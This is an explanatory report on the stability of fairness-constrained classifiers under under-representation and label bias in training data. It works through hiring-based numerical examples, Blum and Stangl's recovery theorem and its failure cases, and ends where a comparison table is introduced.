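# How stable are fairness-constrained classifiers when training data under-represents a group or carries label bias?

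## What is a fairness-constrained classifier, and how can its training data be biased?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. A binary classifier uses two classes, such as "interview" and "reject", and gets its sorting rule from past cases with known answers, called the training data. A fairness-constrained classifier must make few mistakes and also treat groups of people alike by some numerical measure, for example by accepting equal shares of the qualified men and the qualified women. Accuracy and fairness are usually both based on the same training data, so both may suffer if that data has too few members of a disadvantaged group or records some of their successes as failures. A method is stable if its error rate and unfairness, measured on data without these faults, change little as the faults in the training data grow.

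Hiring is a useful example because the faults are easy to picture and the software is already in use. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied a Fortune 500 firm that received about 200 applications per opening and rejected 95% of them on the résumé alone. They trained an ordinary classifier, with no fairness condition, on the firm's records. They estimated that the firm would have hired 32% of the people this classifier chose for interview, compared with 10% of those the recruiters chose. But the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees would have fallen from 9.4% to 4.2%. A lawsuit against the software company Workday is testing whether makers of hiring tools are liable for discrimination, with a class-action hearing set for March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

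### Measuring accuracy and fairness

Suppose 4,000 people apply to an employer, 3,000 from an advantaged group and 1,000 from a disadvantaged one. The disadvantaged group's share of the population, written r, is then 0.25. In each group 40% of applicants are truly qualified; this true share of positives is the group's base rate. (A qualified applicant is a "positive", an unqualified one a "negative".) The classifier takes each applicant's features, written x, such as degrees and work history, and accepts or rejects. Its results might look like this:

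| | Advantaged | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 1,200 | 400 |
| Qualified and accepted | 960 | 240 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 180 | 60 |
| True positive rate | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| False positive rate | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The error rate is the share of people the classifier labels wrongly. Here it rejected 240 + 160 qualified people and accepted 180 + 60 unqualified ones, so it mislabeled 640 of 4,000 people, or 16%. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people it accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people it accepts.

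The equal opportunity difference (EOD) is the gap between the two groups' true positive rates, here 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. An EOD of zero means that qualified applicants in both groups get interviews at the same rate. If the 400 qualified disadvantaged applicants had been interviewed at the other group's rate, 80 more of them (0.2 × 400) would have had an interview.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equal opportunity, the rule that this gap should be zero. It also proposed equalized odds, a stricter rule that requires equal false positive rates as well. The classifier in the table fails both rules, even though its false positive rates match. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (Sharma, Deshpande and Shah, 2023) measured how far a classifier is from equalized odds by averaging the two gaps, which here gives (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1.

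Demographic parity is an older and cruder criterion that requires equal acceptance rates across groups, regardless of who is qualified. The statistical parity difference measures its violation, here 0.38 − 0.30 = 0.08. Hardt and colleagues raised two objections to it. First, when base rates differ, it rules out even a perfect classifier. If 40% of one group and 20% of the other are qualified, accepting exactly the qualified people produces a difference of 0.2. Second, an employer can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. They noted that this can happen without ill will when there is little training data for the second group.

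Equal opportunity and equalized odds always permit the perfect classifier, but they also permit some useless ones, so EOD is of little use without an error rate. A classifier that rejects everybody has a true positive rate of zero in both groups, which gives it a perfect EOD of 0, but its error rate in the example is 40%.

Deleting the column that records group membership usually does not remove bias, because group membership can be predicted from other features, called proxies. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name on a résumé.

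Researchers have built three kinds of methods for making classifiers fairer. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by giving some examples more weight. In-processing constrains the training itself, which then searches for the most accurate rule that meets the fairness condition. Post-processing adjusts the trained classifier's predictions, for instance by using a different cut-off score for each group. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) found 341 publications on such methods, of which 212 used in-processing, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing (some used more than one). Strictly, only in-processing constrains training, but experiments compare all three kinds, and "fair classifier" is the usual name for the product of any of them.

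In its simplest form, the constrained training problem is to minimise the error rate subject to EOD = 0. The employer never sees true error rates or true EODs while solving it. Blum and Stangl (2019) point out in *Recovering from Biased Data* that the learner has only the training data, so it must check the fairness condition there too. A classifier can therefore satisfy equal opportunity perfectly on the employer's training data but violate it among actual applicants.

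### Missing people and wrong labels

Blum and Stangl also introduced the model of biased data that much of the later experimental work uses. The model starts with unbiased data, where q(x) is the true probability that a person with features x is qualified. The most accurate rule based on x alone, called the Bayes optimal classifier, accepts a person when q(x) is above one half. It still makes mistakes, because people with the same features can differ in whether they are qualified. The noise rate δ is the probability that a person's true label differs from this classifier's prediction. In the model, δ is the same for everyone, so q(x) is 1 − δ for people the classifier accepts and δ for those it rejects.

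Bias then enters in a fixed order, and only for the disadvantaged group:

1. Each truly qualified person stays in the training data with probability β_pos, and each truly unqualified person with probability β_neg. This is under-representation bias, and a value of 1 means no bias.
2. Each qualified person who is still there gets the label "unqualified" with probability ν. This is label bias, and here 0 means no bias.

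The advantaged group's data is unchanged. Label bias only changes "qualified" labels to "unqualified". Blum and Stangl had hiring in mind, and worried that a classifier would underestimate the disadvantaged group's qualifications.

Now apply this to the employer's 1,000 disadvantaged applicants, 400 of them qualified. The counts are averages, since the removals and relabellings are random.

| Bias in the training data | Labelled qualified | People in the data | Share labelled qualified |
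|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 1,000 | 40% |
| β_pos = 0.5 | 200 | 800 | 25% |
| ν = 0.5 | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| β_pos = β_neg = 0.5 | 200 | 500 | 40% |
| β_pos = 0.5 and ν = 0.5 | 100 | 800 | 12.5% |

For a group with base rate b, the last column is β_pos(1 − ν)b divided by β_pos b + β_neg(1 − b).

In three of the biased rows, the same 200 people are labelled qualified, but the rest of the data differs. With β_pos = 0.5, the other 200 qualified people are missing. With ν = 0.5, their résumés are still in the data, but they are labelled unqualified. In both cases, the disadvantaged group appears to be qualified less often than the advantaged one (25% and 20% respectively, against 40%), when no such difference exists. This false difference can shift the point at which a classifier starts accepting people. Halving the numbers of both qualified and unqualified applicants removes half the employer's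 evidence about the group but keeps the proportions right.

Researchers use "under-representation" for different things. Ceccon and colleagues remove examples from the whole disadvantaged group at one rate (the β_pos = β_neg row), while in Blum and Stangl's basic version only qualified members of that group go missing. Two experiments on "under-representation" can therefore involve faults with rather different consequences.

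In practice, one cause of under-representation is the hiring process itself. The firm that Li and colleagues studied learned how an applicant turned out only if it interviewed that applicant. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applications and 9.4% of interviews, so they reached the usable data at roughly 0.7 times the rate of everyone else. Nobody can split that figure into β_pos and β_neg, because the firm never found out which of the people it rejected were qualified. It is also plausible that only qualified people would be missing from the data. Blum and Stangl mention that strong candidates from the disadvantaged group may have other options, or may stay away for cultural reasons.

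Labels can be wrong when the "known answer" is somebody's opinion. Somers, writing for MIT Sloan, describes research by Danielle Li, Alan Benson and Kelly Shue on 30,000 management-track employees of a North American retail chain. Women there got higher performance ratings than men but 8.3% lower ratings for "potential", and were 14% less likely to be promoted. If an employer used those potential ratings as labels to train a classifier to find high-potential people, the training data would have something like ν above zero.

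A field experiment allows a rough guess at the size of ν. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies and assigned the names at random. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, which is 9% of the average reply rate for Black names. If an employer uses past replies as its label for "qualified", and equally good applications deserve equal answers, then about 8% of the Black applicants who should have had a positive label lost it, so ν is about 0.08. The most discriminatory fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the lost replies, and at those firms ν would be more than twice as high. That is still far below the 0.9 at which Sharma and colleagues end their tests, so the upper part of their range is better read as a stress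 test than as a description of hiring at large American firms.

The model's weakest assumption is probably that coin flips decide which qualified people are missing from the data, since real gatekeepers do not choose at random. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers a hiring manager who sets a higher bar for African Americans. Fewer of them enter the data, as in the model, but those who do are unusually good in ways the résumé does not show. An algorithm trained on their later productivity then overrates African American applicants, and the more biased the manager was, the more of them it hires. Having little data on a group can therefore bias a classifier in opposite directions, depending on which members are missing.

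### Why the test data stays untouched

Experimenters test how these faults affect a method by creating them on purpose, which is called bias injection. They split a dataset in two, remove or relabel a known number of people in the training part, and train the classifier on the result. They then score it on the other part, the clean test set, which keeps its original people and labels.

If the test data had the same faults, reproducing them would improve a classifier's score. In the earlier example, 400 of the 1,000 disadvantaged applicants are qualified, but with ν = 0.5 in the test labels, only 200 are labeled qualified. A perfect classifier accepts all 400, so it appears to make 200 mistakes. A classifier that rejects all 1,000 also appears to make 200 mistakes, so the two have the same measured accuracy, even though the second actually makes 400 mistakes.

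Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, show a milder case of this. They under-sampled one group and then applied a pre-processing method that removes correlations between group membership and the other features. The method seemed to help more as the bias grew when it was scored on the biased data, but performance on the original data did not improve significantly. *ABCFair* (2024) used a dataset of school performance with both biased and unbiased labels, and found that methods with a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

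Datasets with two sets of labels are rare, however, and in most experiments "clean" data is just data the experimenter has not altered. Ceccon and colleagues define "unbiased" in a footnote as a simple random sample of the original dataset. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that even the standard datasets are not perfectly fair or representative, and that injected bias cannot re-create what happens in the real world. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) includes a warning to interpret its results cautiously, because nobody can determine the unbiased labels. Akpinar and colleagues recommend using their tool only on synthetic data, where the truth is known by construction, unless the user understands the biases of a real dataset in depth.

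The assumption matters most when little bias is injected. Suppose the employer's original records already mislabel 10% of qualified disadvantaged applicants. If an experimenter then injects ν = 0.5, the true ν in the training data is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is a small discrepancy. The run labelled "no bias" really has ν = 0.1, as do the test labels used to score every run. Such an experiment can still show whether a method holds up as bias is added, but it is a much poorer guide to how fair the method was to begin with.

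## How does each kind of bias change what a classifier learns?

Suppose 100 applicants from the disadvantaged group have identical features and 70 of them are qualified, so q(x) = 0.7. The Bayes optimal classifier accepts all 100. If only a quarter of qualified applicants reach the training data (β_pos = 0.25), an average of 17.5 remain, along with all 30 unqualified applicants. The qualified share among applicants with these features then drops to 17.5/47.5, or 0.37. A classifier that fits this data well rejects everyone with these features.

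The same count works for any value of q(x), shortened to q from here on. Of the people with features x, a fraction β_pos q survive as true positives and a fraction β_neg(1 − q) survive as true negatives. Label bias then leaves β_pos(1 − ν)q with a positive label. The positive probability in the biased data is therefore

β_pos(1 − ν)q / (β_pos q + β_neg(1 − q)).

Dividing top and bottom by β_pos, and writing c for the ratio β_neg/β_pos, gives the form that Sharma and Deshpande (2024) prove in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*:

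biased q = (1 − ν)q / ((1 − c)q + c).

The ratio c is 1 when positives and negatives go missing at the same rate, and above 1 when positives go missing more often. When c = 1 and ν = 0, the formula reduces to q.

### How far the bar moves

A classifier that maximises accuracy on the biased data, and can tell who belongs to the group, accepts a member when the biased q is at least 1/2. Multiplying out gives 2(1 − ν)q ≥ (1 − c)q + c, and collecting the terms in q gives

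q ≥ c / (c + 1 − 2ν).

The right-hand side is the bar that a member of the disadvantaged group now has to clear. Without bias it is 1/2.

| Bias in the training data | c | Bar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| β_pos = 0.25 | 4 | 0.8 |
| ν = 0.25 | 1 | 0.67 |
| β_pos = β_neg = 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| β_pos = 0.25 and ν = 0.25 | 4 | 0.89 |
| β_neg = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

The fourth row is uniform under-representation, where the group loses three quarters of its members regardless of who is qualified. The bar doesn't move. The only harm is a smaller sample, which makes any estimate about the group roughly twice as noisy. More data of the same kind would fix this, but it wouldn't fix the second row, where the fault depends on the label and a classifier would learn a bar of 0.8 even with unlimited data. This difference probably explains much of why Ceccon and colleagues, who removed people uniformly,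 found label bias far more damaging to fairness than under-representation.

Mislabelling positives also raises the acceptance threshold more than removing the same share of them. Flipping the labels of a share ν of the positives has the same effect as removing a share 2ν, because each flipped label both removes a positive and adds a negative. For example, the threshold rises to 0.67 if half the qualified applicants are missing or if a quarter of them are mislabelled.

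When ν is above 0.5, the classifier accepts nobody in the group. Even an applicant who is certain to be qualified (q = 1) gets a positive label with probability 1 − ν, which is below one half, and everyone else's biased q is lower still. The values of β_pos and β_neg do not change this.

The limit of 0.5 assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same. For a lender, a default usually costs more than a repaid loan earns. If it costs four times as much, the lender should approve only people whose chance of repaying is at least 0.8, and label bias then excludes the whole group once ν passes 0.2. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, found a similar effect in FICO credit scores. They scaled down the recorded repayment probabilities of Black borrowers by a constant factor, which has the same effect as flipping labels. At fairly low levels of bias, the most profitable rule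 excluded every Black borrower. White borrowers' cut-off did not move, because a lender with no fairness constraint and a separate cut-off for each group learns each cut-off from that group's data alone.

A higher bar changes the decision only for people whose q lies between the old bar and the new one. In Blum and Stangl's model, q is either 1 − δ or δ, so the classifier's decisions don't change until the bar passes 1 − δ, when it rejects the entire group. Their illustration uses δ = 1/3 and β_pos = 1/3. The bar is then 0.75 and the best applicants have q = 0.67, so the most accurate rule on the biased data is to reject everyone in the group. With δ = 0.1, rejecting the whole group would require β_pos alone to fall below about 0.11 or ν alone to rise above about 0.44. With δ = 0, the good applicants have q = 1, and no amount of removal can push the bar that high, so a classifier with enough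 data still learns the right rule. Real applicants have many different values of q, so a rising bar would exclude them gradually.

Sharma and Deshpande also prove that neither fault changes the order of applicants within the group, since someone with a higher q always has a higher biased q. The biased data therefore still shows who the stronger candidates are, and only the cut-off is wrong. This gives a fairness constraint a chance of undoing the damage.

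### When the classifier cannot identify the group

The bar above applies to a classifier that can tell who is in the disadvantaged group, either from a column in the data or from proxies. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) worked out what happens when it can't in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*. For each set of features x, a classifier learns an average of the two groups' probabilities of a positive label, weighted by how likely a person with those features is to belong to each group. If the features reveal the group, one weight is nearly 1 and nearly all the distortion falls on predictions for the mislabelled group, but if they carry no information about the group, the distortion is spread across both groups.

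Suppose a quarter of the employer's applicants are disadvantaged, ν is 0.25, and q(x) is the same in both groups. A classifier that cannot infer group membership learns 0.75q + 0.25 × 0.75q, or about 0.94q, so its threshold on q is 0.53 for all applicants. A classifier that can identify the group applies a threshold of 0.67 to disadvantaged applicants and 0.5 to the rest. The first classifier is slightly too strict with everyone but creates no gap between groups, so an EOD near zero is not evidence that the labels were right.

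Jones and colleagues tested this on skin photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays, using eleven combinations of dataset and group. They first trained models to predict the group from the image and scored them by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUCs ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal images to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. They then relabelled 25% of one group's positives as negatives, trained disease classifiers, and tested them on clean data. Where the AUC was below 0.9, they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above that, the mislabelled group's losses tended to grow with the AUC, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

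The contrast is sharper in mammograms. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise dense breast tissue. In each experiment, they mislabelled 30% of one group's patients in the milder of the two "dense" categories. When the group was the 2.7% of images from Fujifilm machines, which a model can identify perfectly, the group's true positive rate fell from 0.923 to 0.750. When the group was a random third of all images, which no model can identify, the rate fell from 0.916 to 0.910.

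Both figures depend on a cut-off chosen with clean labels. Stanley and colleagues set the cut-off so that the model would wrongly flag 10% of negatives in a separate validation set. When they mislabelled images from Hologic machines, which made up 89% of the total, the true positive rate for those images was 0.898 with clean validation labels and 0.518 with biased ones. The model and its scores were the same, but the cut-off changed. The mislabelled positives had high scores and counted as wrongly flagged negatives, so keeping the rate at 10% required a much higher cut-off.

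### What a fairness constraint measures on biased data

Bias changes some of the rates that fairness constraints compare but not others. The example classifier from the hiring table accepts 240 of the 400 qualified disadvantaged applicants and 60 of the 600 unqualified ones. To illustrate the effect of bias, the next table keeps this classifier fixed and gives the rates that the employer would measure on average for this group.

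| Bias in the data | True positive rate | False positive rate | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| β_pos = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.225 |
| ν = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.30 |
| β_pos = β_neg = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| β_pos = 0.5 and ν = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.225 |

The true positive rate never moves. Each qualified applicant keeps a place in the data and a positive label with probability β_pos(1 − ν), whatever their features. In the last row that probability is 0.25, so 100 of the 400 qualified applicants remain visibly qualified, and 60 of the 240 accepted ones do. Both halves of the fraction shrink by the same factor, which cancels. The advantaged group's rate is 0.8 throughout, so the measured EOD is 0.2 in every row, and that is also its true value. Blum and Stangl proved this for the Bayes optimal classifier. Sharma and Deshpande extended it to every classifier: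 the ones that satisfy equal opportunity on the biased data are exactly those that satisfy it on the true distribution. (With 100 visible positives in place of 400, the estimate is of course noisier.)

Removal doesn't change the measured false positive rate, since the unqualified people who remain are a random sample of all unqualified people, but label bias does. With ν = 0.5, the 800 people labelled "unqualified" include 200 who are qualified. The classifier accepts 120 of those and 60 of the 600 who are truly unqualified, so the measured false positive rate is 180/800, or 0.225. The advantaged group's rate is 0.1, so the employer would see a gap even though the two groups' true rates are equal.

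The false gap can make equalized odds rule out the right classifier. Blum and Stangl consider a perfect classifier, with a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups. When ν is above zero, some qualified people in the disadvantaged group are labelled unqualified, so the classifier's correct predictions for them count as false positives. No rule for that group can achieve both rates on such labels, so training that requires equalized odds has to discard the perfect classifier. Liao and Naghizadeh measured the effect of equalising false positive rates alone. Their lending rule kept the gap in false positive rates below 0.01 when they trained it on the original credit data, but the gap reached about 0.04 when they trained it on biased data and applied it to the original data.

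Acceptance rates, which demographic parity compares, have the opposite weakness. Flipping labels doesn't change who is in the data or whom the classifier accepts, so the rate stays at 0.30. Removing only qualified people lowers the rate, because a smaller share of the remaining people are qualified. With β_pos = 0.5, the classifier accepts 120 + 60 of 800 people, a rate of 0.225, and the measured statistical parity difference is 0.155 instead of the true 0.08. In an example from Blum and Stangl, half of each group is qualified and β_pos is 0.5. On the biased data, a perfect classifier then accepts one third of the disadvantaged group and one half of the other, so it fails demographic parity.

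Sharma and Deshpande remark that their equal opportunity result extends easily to demographic parity, and in a later proof they treat acceptance rates as unchanged by the bias. The arithmetic above suggests that this assumption is correct for label flipping and uniform removal, but generally wrong when β_pos and β_neg differ.

The true positive rate is immune because the label bias only turns positive labels negative. If some unqualified people also get positive labels, the measured rate becomes an average of the true and false positive rates. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, consider two identical groups, one with clean labels and one with labels flipped equally often in both directions. A single rule for both groups can have equal measured true positive rates only if its actual true and false positive rates are the same. Such a rule is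 useless because it accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often. They then flipped 30% of women's labels, in both directions, in Adult, a set of census records for predicting income. Requiring equal true positive rates cut accuracy for men from 80.4% to 73.0%, although the men's labels were unchanged.

### When the fault depends on a person's features

Both the bar formula and the cancelling factor assume that β_pos, β_neg and ν are the same for everyone in the disadvantaged group with the same true label. Suppose recruiters distrust one college and mislabel half of its qualified graduates, but nobody else. The formula still holds at each x with the local value of ν, but the group no longer has a single bar, and the order of applicants can change. A graduate of that college with q = 0.8 has a biased q of 0.4, so they rank below an applicant from elsewhere with q = 0.6, and no single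 cut-off for the group can correct that order.

The argument for true positive rates relies on a cancellation, which holds in Sharma and Deshpande's proof because the biased label depends only on a person's group and true label. The cancellation can fail if the label also depends on other traits, such as having an unconventional résumé. In the earlier example, the classifier accepts 240 of the 400 qualified applicants. If 200 again go missing, but they are mostly people with unconventional résumés whom the classifier would reject, then 140 might come from the 160 it rejects and 60 from the 240 it accepts. That leaves 200 applicants, of whom the classifier accepts 180. The measured true positive rate is 0.9, higher than the advantaged group's 0.8, while the real one is still 0.6. The employer would conclude that the classifier favours the disadvantaged group, and an equal opportunity constraint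 would push the classifier towards widening the real gap.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) examine in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* what we can conclude without assuming that label flips are random. They show that the measured true positive rate is correct only if the classifier accepts hidden positives (positives labelled negative) as often as visible ones. If we don't know how often it accepts hidden positives, we can only put bounds on the true rate. Suppose the employer's data has 200 visible positives, of which the classifier accepts 120, and 200 hidden ones. The classifier might accept none or all of the hidden ones, so the true rate could be anywhere from 120/400 to 320/400, or 0.3 to 0.8.

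Fogliato and colleagues applied their analysis to COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A "positive" is a defendant who reoffends, but the label records only whether the police made an arrest. They supposed that 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught, enough to make the white reoffending rate equal to the recorded Black one. Under that assumption, the score's true AUC for white defendants could be as low as 0.51 or as high as 0.84, compared with about 0.69 on the arrest data. They also thought it unlikely that the score would be better at identifying reoffenders who escaped arrest than those who were arrested. If it is not better, the measured true positive rate for white defendants is, if anything, too high.

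## Can a fairness constraint undo the bias?

In Blum and Stangl's model of biased data, a fairness constraint can often undo the bias. They proved that, of all the classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity on the biased data, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on that data is the Bayes optimal classifier for the true distribution. This holds as long as the disadvantaged group is not too large and the labels are not too noisy, with the exact limits given by two inequalities. Even an employer who cares only about accuracy therefore has a reason to impose the constraint, and can do so without knowing how much bias there is or of which kind.

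### The recovery theorem

Call an applicant "strong" if the Bayes optimal classifier accepts them and "weak" if it rejects them. A strong applicant is qualified with probability 1 − δ and a weak one with probability δ. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The same share of each group is strong, and δ is the same for everyone. Base rates are then equal too.
- Only the disadvantaged group's data is biased, and the bias depends only on a person's true label.
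- The classifier knows each person's group, or can infer it, so it can apply a different rule to each group.
- Training data is unlimited, and training finds the best permitted classifier exactly.

The two groups may need different rules, for instance because a particular degree means more in one group than in the other. Blum and Stangl point out that if one rule were best for both, the employer could learn it from the advantaged group's clean data and ignore the biased data.

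Under these assumptions, recovery follows if both of these hold:

Reject-all inequality: (1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r[(1 − δ)β_pos(1 − 2ν) − δβ_neg] > 0

Accept-all inequality: (1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r[(1 − δ)β_neg − δβ_pos(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The right classifier makes fewer mistakes on the biased data than one that rejects everybody when the reject-all inequality holds, and fewer than one that accepts everybody when the accept-all inequality holds. In both inequalities, the term with (1 − r) comes from the advantaged group and the term in square brackets comes from the disadvantaged group. The bracketed term in the reject-all inequality is negative exactly when the bar from the previous section is above 1 − δ, which is when an unconstrained classifier rejects the whole disadvantaged group. The constraint can still prevent that rejection if the advantaged group's term is large enough.

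### A case where the constraint works

Suppose r = 0.25, δ = 0.2, β_pos = 0.2, β_neg = 1 and ν = 0.4. Four fifths of the qualified disadvantaged applicants are then missing from the training data, and 40% of those who remain have the wrong label. Suppose also that the employer has had 9,000 advantaged and 3,000 disadvantaged applicants, and that a third of each group is strong. The base rate is then 40% in both groups, as in the earlier hiring example.

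Of the 1,000 strong disadvantaged applicants, 800 are qualified. Only 160 of those reach the training data, and 64 of the 160 lose their label. All 200 unqualified ones stay. The training data looks like this on average:

| | Labelled qualified | Labelled unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, strong | 2,400 | 600 |
| Advantaged, weak | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| Disadvantaged, strong | 96 | 264 |
| Disadvantaged, weak | 48 | 1,632 |

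Here is how four classifiers score:

| Classifier | Mistakes on the biased data | Mistakes among all 12,000 applicants | Satisfies equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the strong in both groups | 2,112 | 2,400 | Yes |
| Accepts only the strong advantaged | 1,944 | 3,000 | No |
| Rejects everyone | 3,744 | 4,800 | Yes |
| Accepts everyone | 7,296 | 7,200 | Yes |

Unconstrained training picks the classifier in the second row because it makes the fewest mistakes on the biased data. Its real error rate is 25%, and it selects nobody from the disadvantaged group for an interview. The equal opportunity constraint rules it out because its true positive rate is 0.67 in the advantaged group and zero in the disadvantaged group. The best remaining classifier is the correct one, with an error rate of 20% and an EOD of zero.

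The left-hand sides of the two inequalities are 0.408 and 0.648. Multiplying 0.408 by the 4,000 strong applicants gives 1,632, the number of extra mistakes the reject-everyone classifier makes on the biased data compared with the right classifier (3,744 − 2,112). Multiplying 0.648 by the 8,000 weak applicants gives 5,184, the number of extra mistakes the accept-everyone classifier makes.

### Why no other fair classifier wins

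The table has only three fair classifiers, and there are many more. Blum and Stangl's proof shows that the others don't matter.

1. The right classifier satisfies the constraint on the biased data. Its true positive rate is the same in both groups (0.67 in the example), and the bias doesn't change the measured rate.
2. Now take a fair classifier that rejects some strong people and accepts some weak ones in the same group. With δ = 0.2, 100 weak applicants include 20 qualified people, and so do 25 strong ones. Swapping 100 accepted weak applicants for 25 rejected strong ones leaves the true positive rate alone and cuts the number of unqualified people accepted from 80 to 5. The swap therefore keeps the classifier fair and reduces its mistakes, on the biased data as well as in truth.
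3. Once no such swaps are left, a classifier can depart from the right one in only one direction per group. Equal true positive rates then require the same departure in both groups, such as rejecting 30% of the strong in each. The number of mistakes changes in proportion to this percentage, so it is lowest at 0% or at 100%. At 0% the classifier is the right one. At 100% it rejects everyone or, if the departure was to accept weak people, accepts everyone.

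The two inequalities check those extremes. In the example, rejecting the strong disadvantaged applicants saves 168 apparent mistakes (264 − 96). But the constraint then requires rejecting the strong advantaged applicants too, which adds 1,800 mistakes, far more than the 168 saved, because the advantaged group is large and its labels are clean.

### When the constraint makes things worse

The argument fails if the disadvantaged group is large and even the best classifier is often wrong. Suppose r = 0.5, δ = 0.4, β_pos = 0.1, β_neg = 1 and ν = 0, with 2,000 applicants in each group, half of them strong. Of the 1,000 strong applicants in the advantaged group, 600 are qualified and 400 are not. For strong applicants in the disadvantaged group, the data still includes all 400 unqualified people but only 60 of the 600 qualified ones.

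Rejecting strong applicants in both groups now avoids 340 apparent mistakes in the disadvantaged group and adds 200 in the advantaged one. The reject-all inequality fails, with a left-hand side of −0.07, and the constrained classifier rejects all 4,000 applicants. Its EOD is zero and its true error rate is 50%. An unconstrained classifier would reject only the disadvantaged group, for an error rate of 45%, and the Bayes optimal classifier has an error rate of 40%. The constraint therefore doubles the loss in accuracy, from 5 to 10 percentage points, without getting anyone in the disadvantaged group an interview.

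This is a fairly extreme case. With everything else unchanged, the constraint recovers the right classifier if β_pos is above one third, or if the disadvantaged group is less than about 37% of applicants. Sharma and Deshpande plot an even noisier case, with δ = 0.45, but r = 0.25 and ν = 0.05. In that case, the inequalities imply that if no unqualified people are missing from the data, recovery fails only when β_pos is below about 0.30. Recovery also succeeds when both β_pos and β_neg are close to zero, because a group with hardly any data has little influence on the total error.

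For some values of r and δ, no amount of bias prevents recovery. The next table gives the noise rate below which this is true.

| Disadvantaged share r | If people are missing but no labels are wrong | For any mixture of missing people and wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | No guarantee |

The last column comes from the worst possible case, in which every strong disadvantaged applicant is in the data with the label "unqualified". The reject-all inequality then becomes (1 − r)(1 − 2δ) > r. An employer could check this without knowing anything about the bias, because it knows r from its applications, and δ can't be higher than the error rate of any existing classifier on the advantaged group, whose labels are clean by assumption. In the first hiring table of this report that error rate was 14%, so the left side is at least 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.54,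 which is above r = 0.25. Under the theorem's assumptions, equal opportunity would recover the right classifier for this employer even with ν = 0.9, where an unconstrained classifier accepts nobody in the disadvantaged group.

### Unequal base rates and borderline applicants

Whether a fairness constraint can recover the most accurate classifier depends heavily on the assumption of equal base rates. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) notes that this classifier may violate fairness constraints on the true distribution. If it does, a constraint cannot recover it even from perfect data. Suppose δ = 0.2 in both groups, but 40% of the advantaged group is qualified and only 30% of the disadvantaged one. The Bayes optimal classifier's true positive rates are then 0.67 and 0.44. Because these differ, equal opportunity excludes that classifier,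 and training under the constraint can only produce a less accurate one.

Blum and Stangl concede that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend the assumption in others, such as when two groups commit a crime at similar rates but the police arrest one group far more often. An employer can't tell from the biased data whether the assumption holds, because a group's low recorded success rate could come from bias, a real difference, or both.

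The other strong assumption is that q(x) takes only two values, so that nobody is a borderline case. Sharma and Deshpande's version of the proof makes it possible to see what happens without this. They treat the constraint as a price λ that training pays for a gap in true positive rates. For a given λ, and with b for the base rate and c for β_neg/β_pos, the best classifier accepts people whose q is at least:

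- 1 / (1 + (1 − 2ν)/c + λ/(β_neg r b)) in the disadvantaged group
- 1 / (2 − λ/((1 − r)b)) in the advantaged group

In the successful example, with no constraint (λ = 0), the bar is 0.96 for the disadvantaged group and 0.5 for the advantaged group. Increasing λ lowers the first bar and raises the second, and at λ = 0.1 they are 0.49 and 0.60. The higher bar doesn't change any decisions in the advantaged group, because everyone in it has a q of either 0.8 or 0.2. Any λ between about 0.02 and 0.22 produces the same correct decisions.

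Now suppose that q varies smoothly and has the same distribution in both groups. Equal true positive rates then require the same bar for both, and setting the two formulas equal gives 0.57. Recovery is no longer exact, because applicants in both groups with q between 0.5 and 0.57 lose interviews they should get. But the disadvantaged group's bar falls from 0.96 to 0.57, so most of the benefit remains. The shared bar moves further from 0.5 as the bias worsens or the disadvantaged group gets larger. In the failed example it would be 0.65.

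### Which constraints recover from which bias

According to Blum and Stangl, a constraint can fail by excluding the right classifier on the biased data or by permitting a wrong one that looks better there. The inequalities prevent the second failure for the three constraints below, so these constraints differ in whether the right classifier satisfies them on the biased data. "Yes" in this table means that the constraint recovers the right classifier whenever both inequalities hold.

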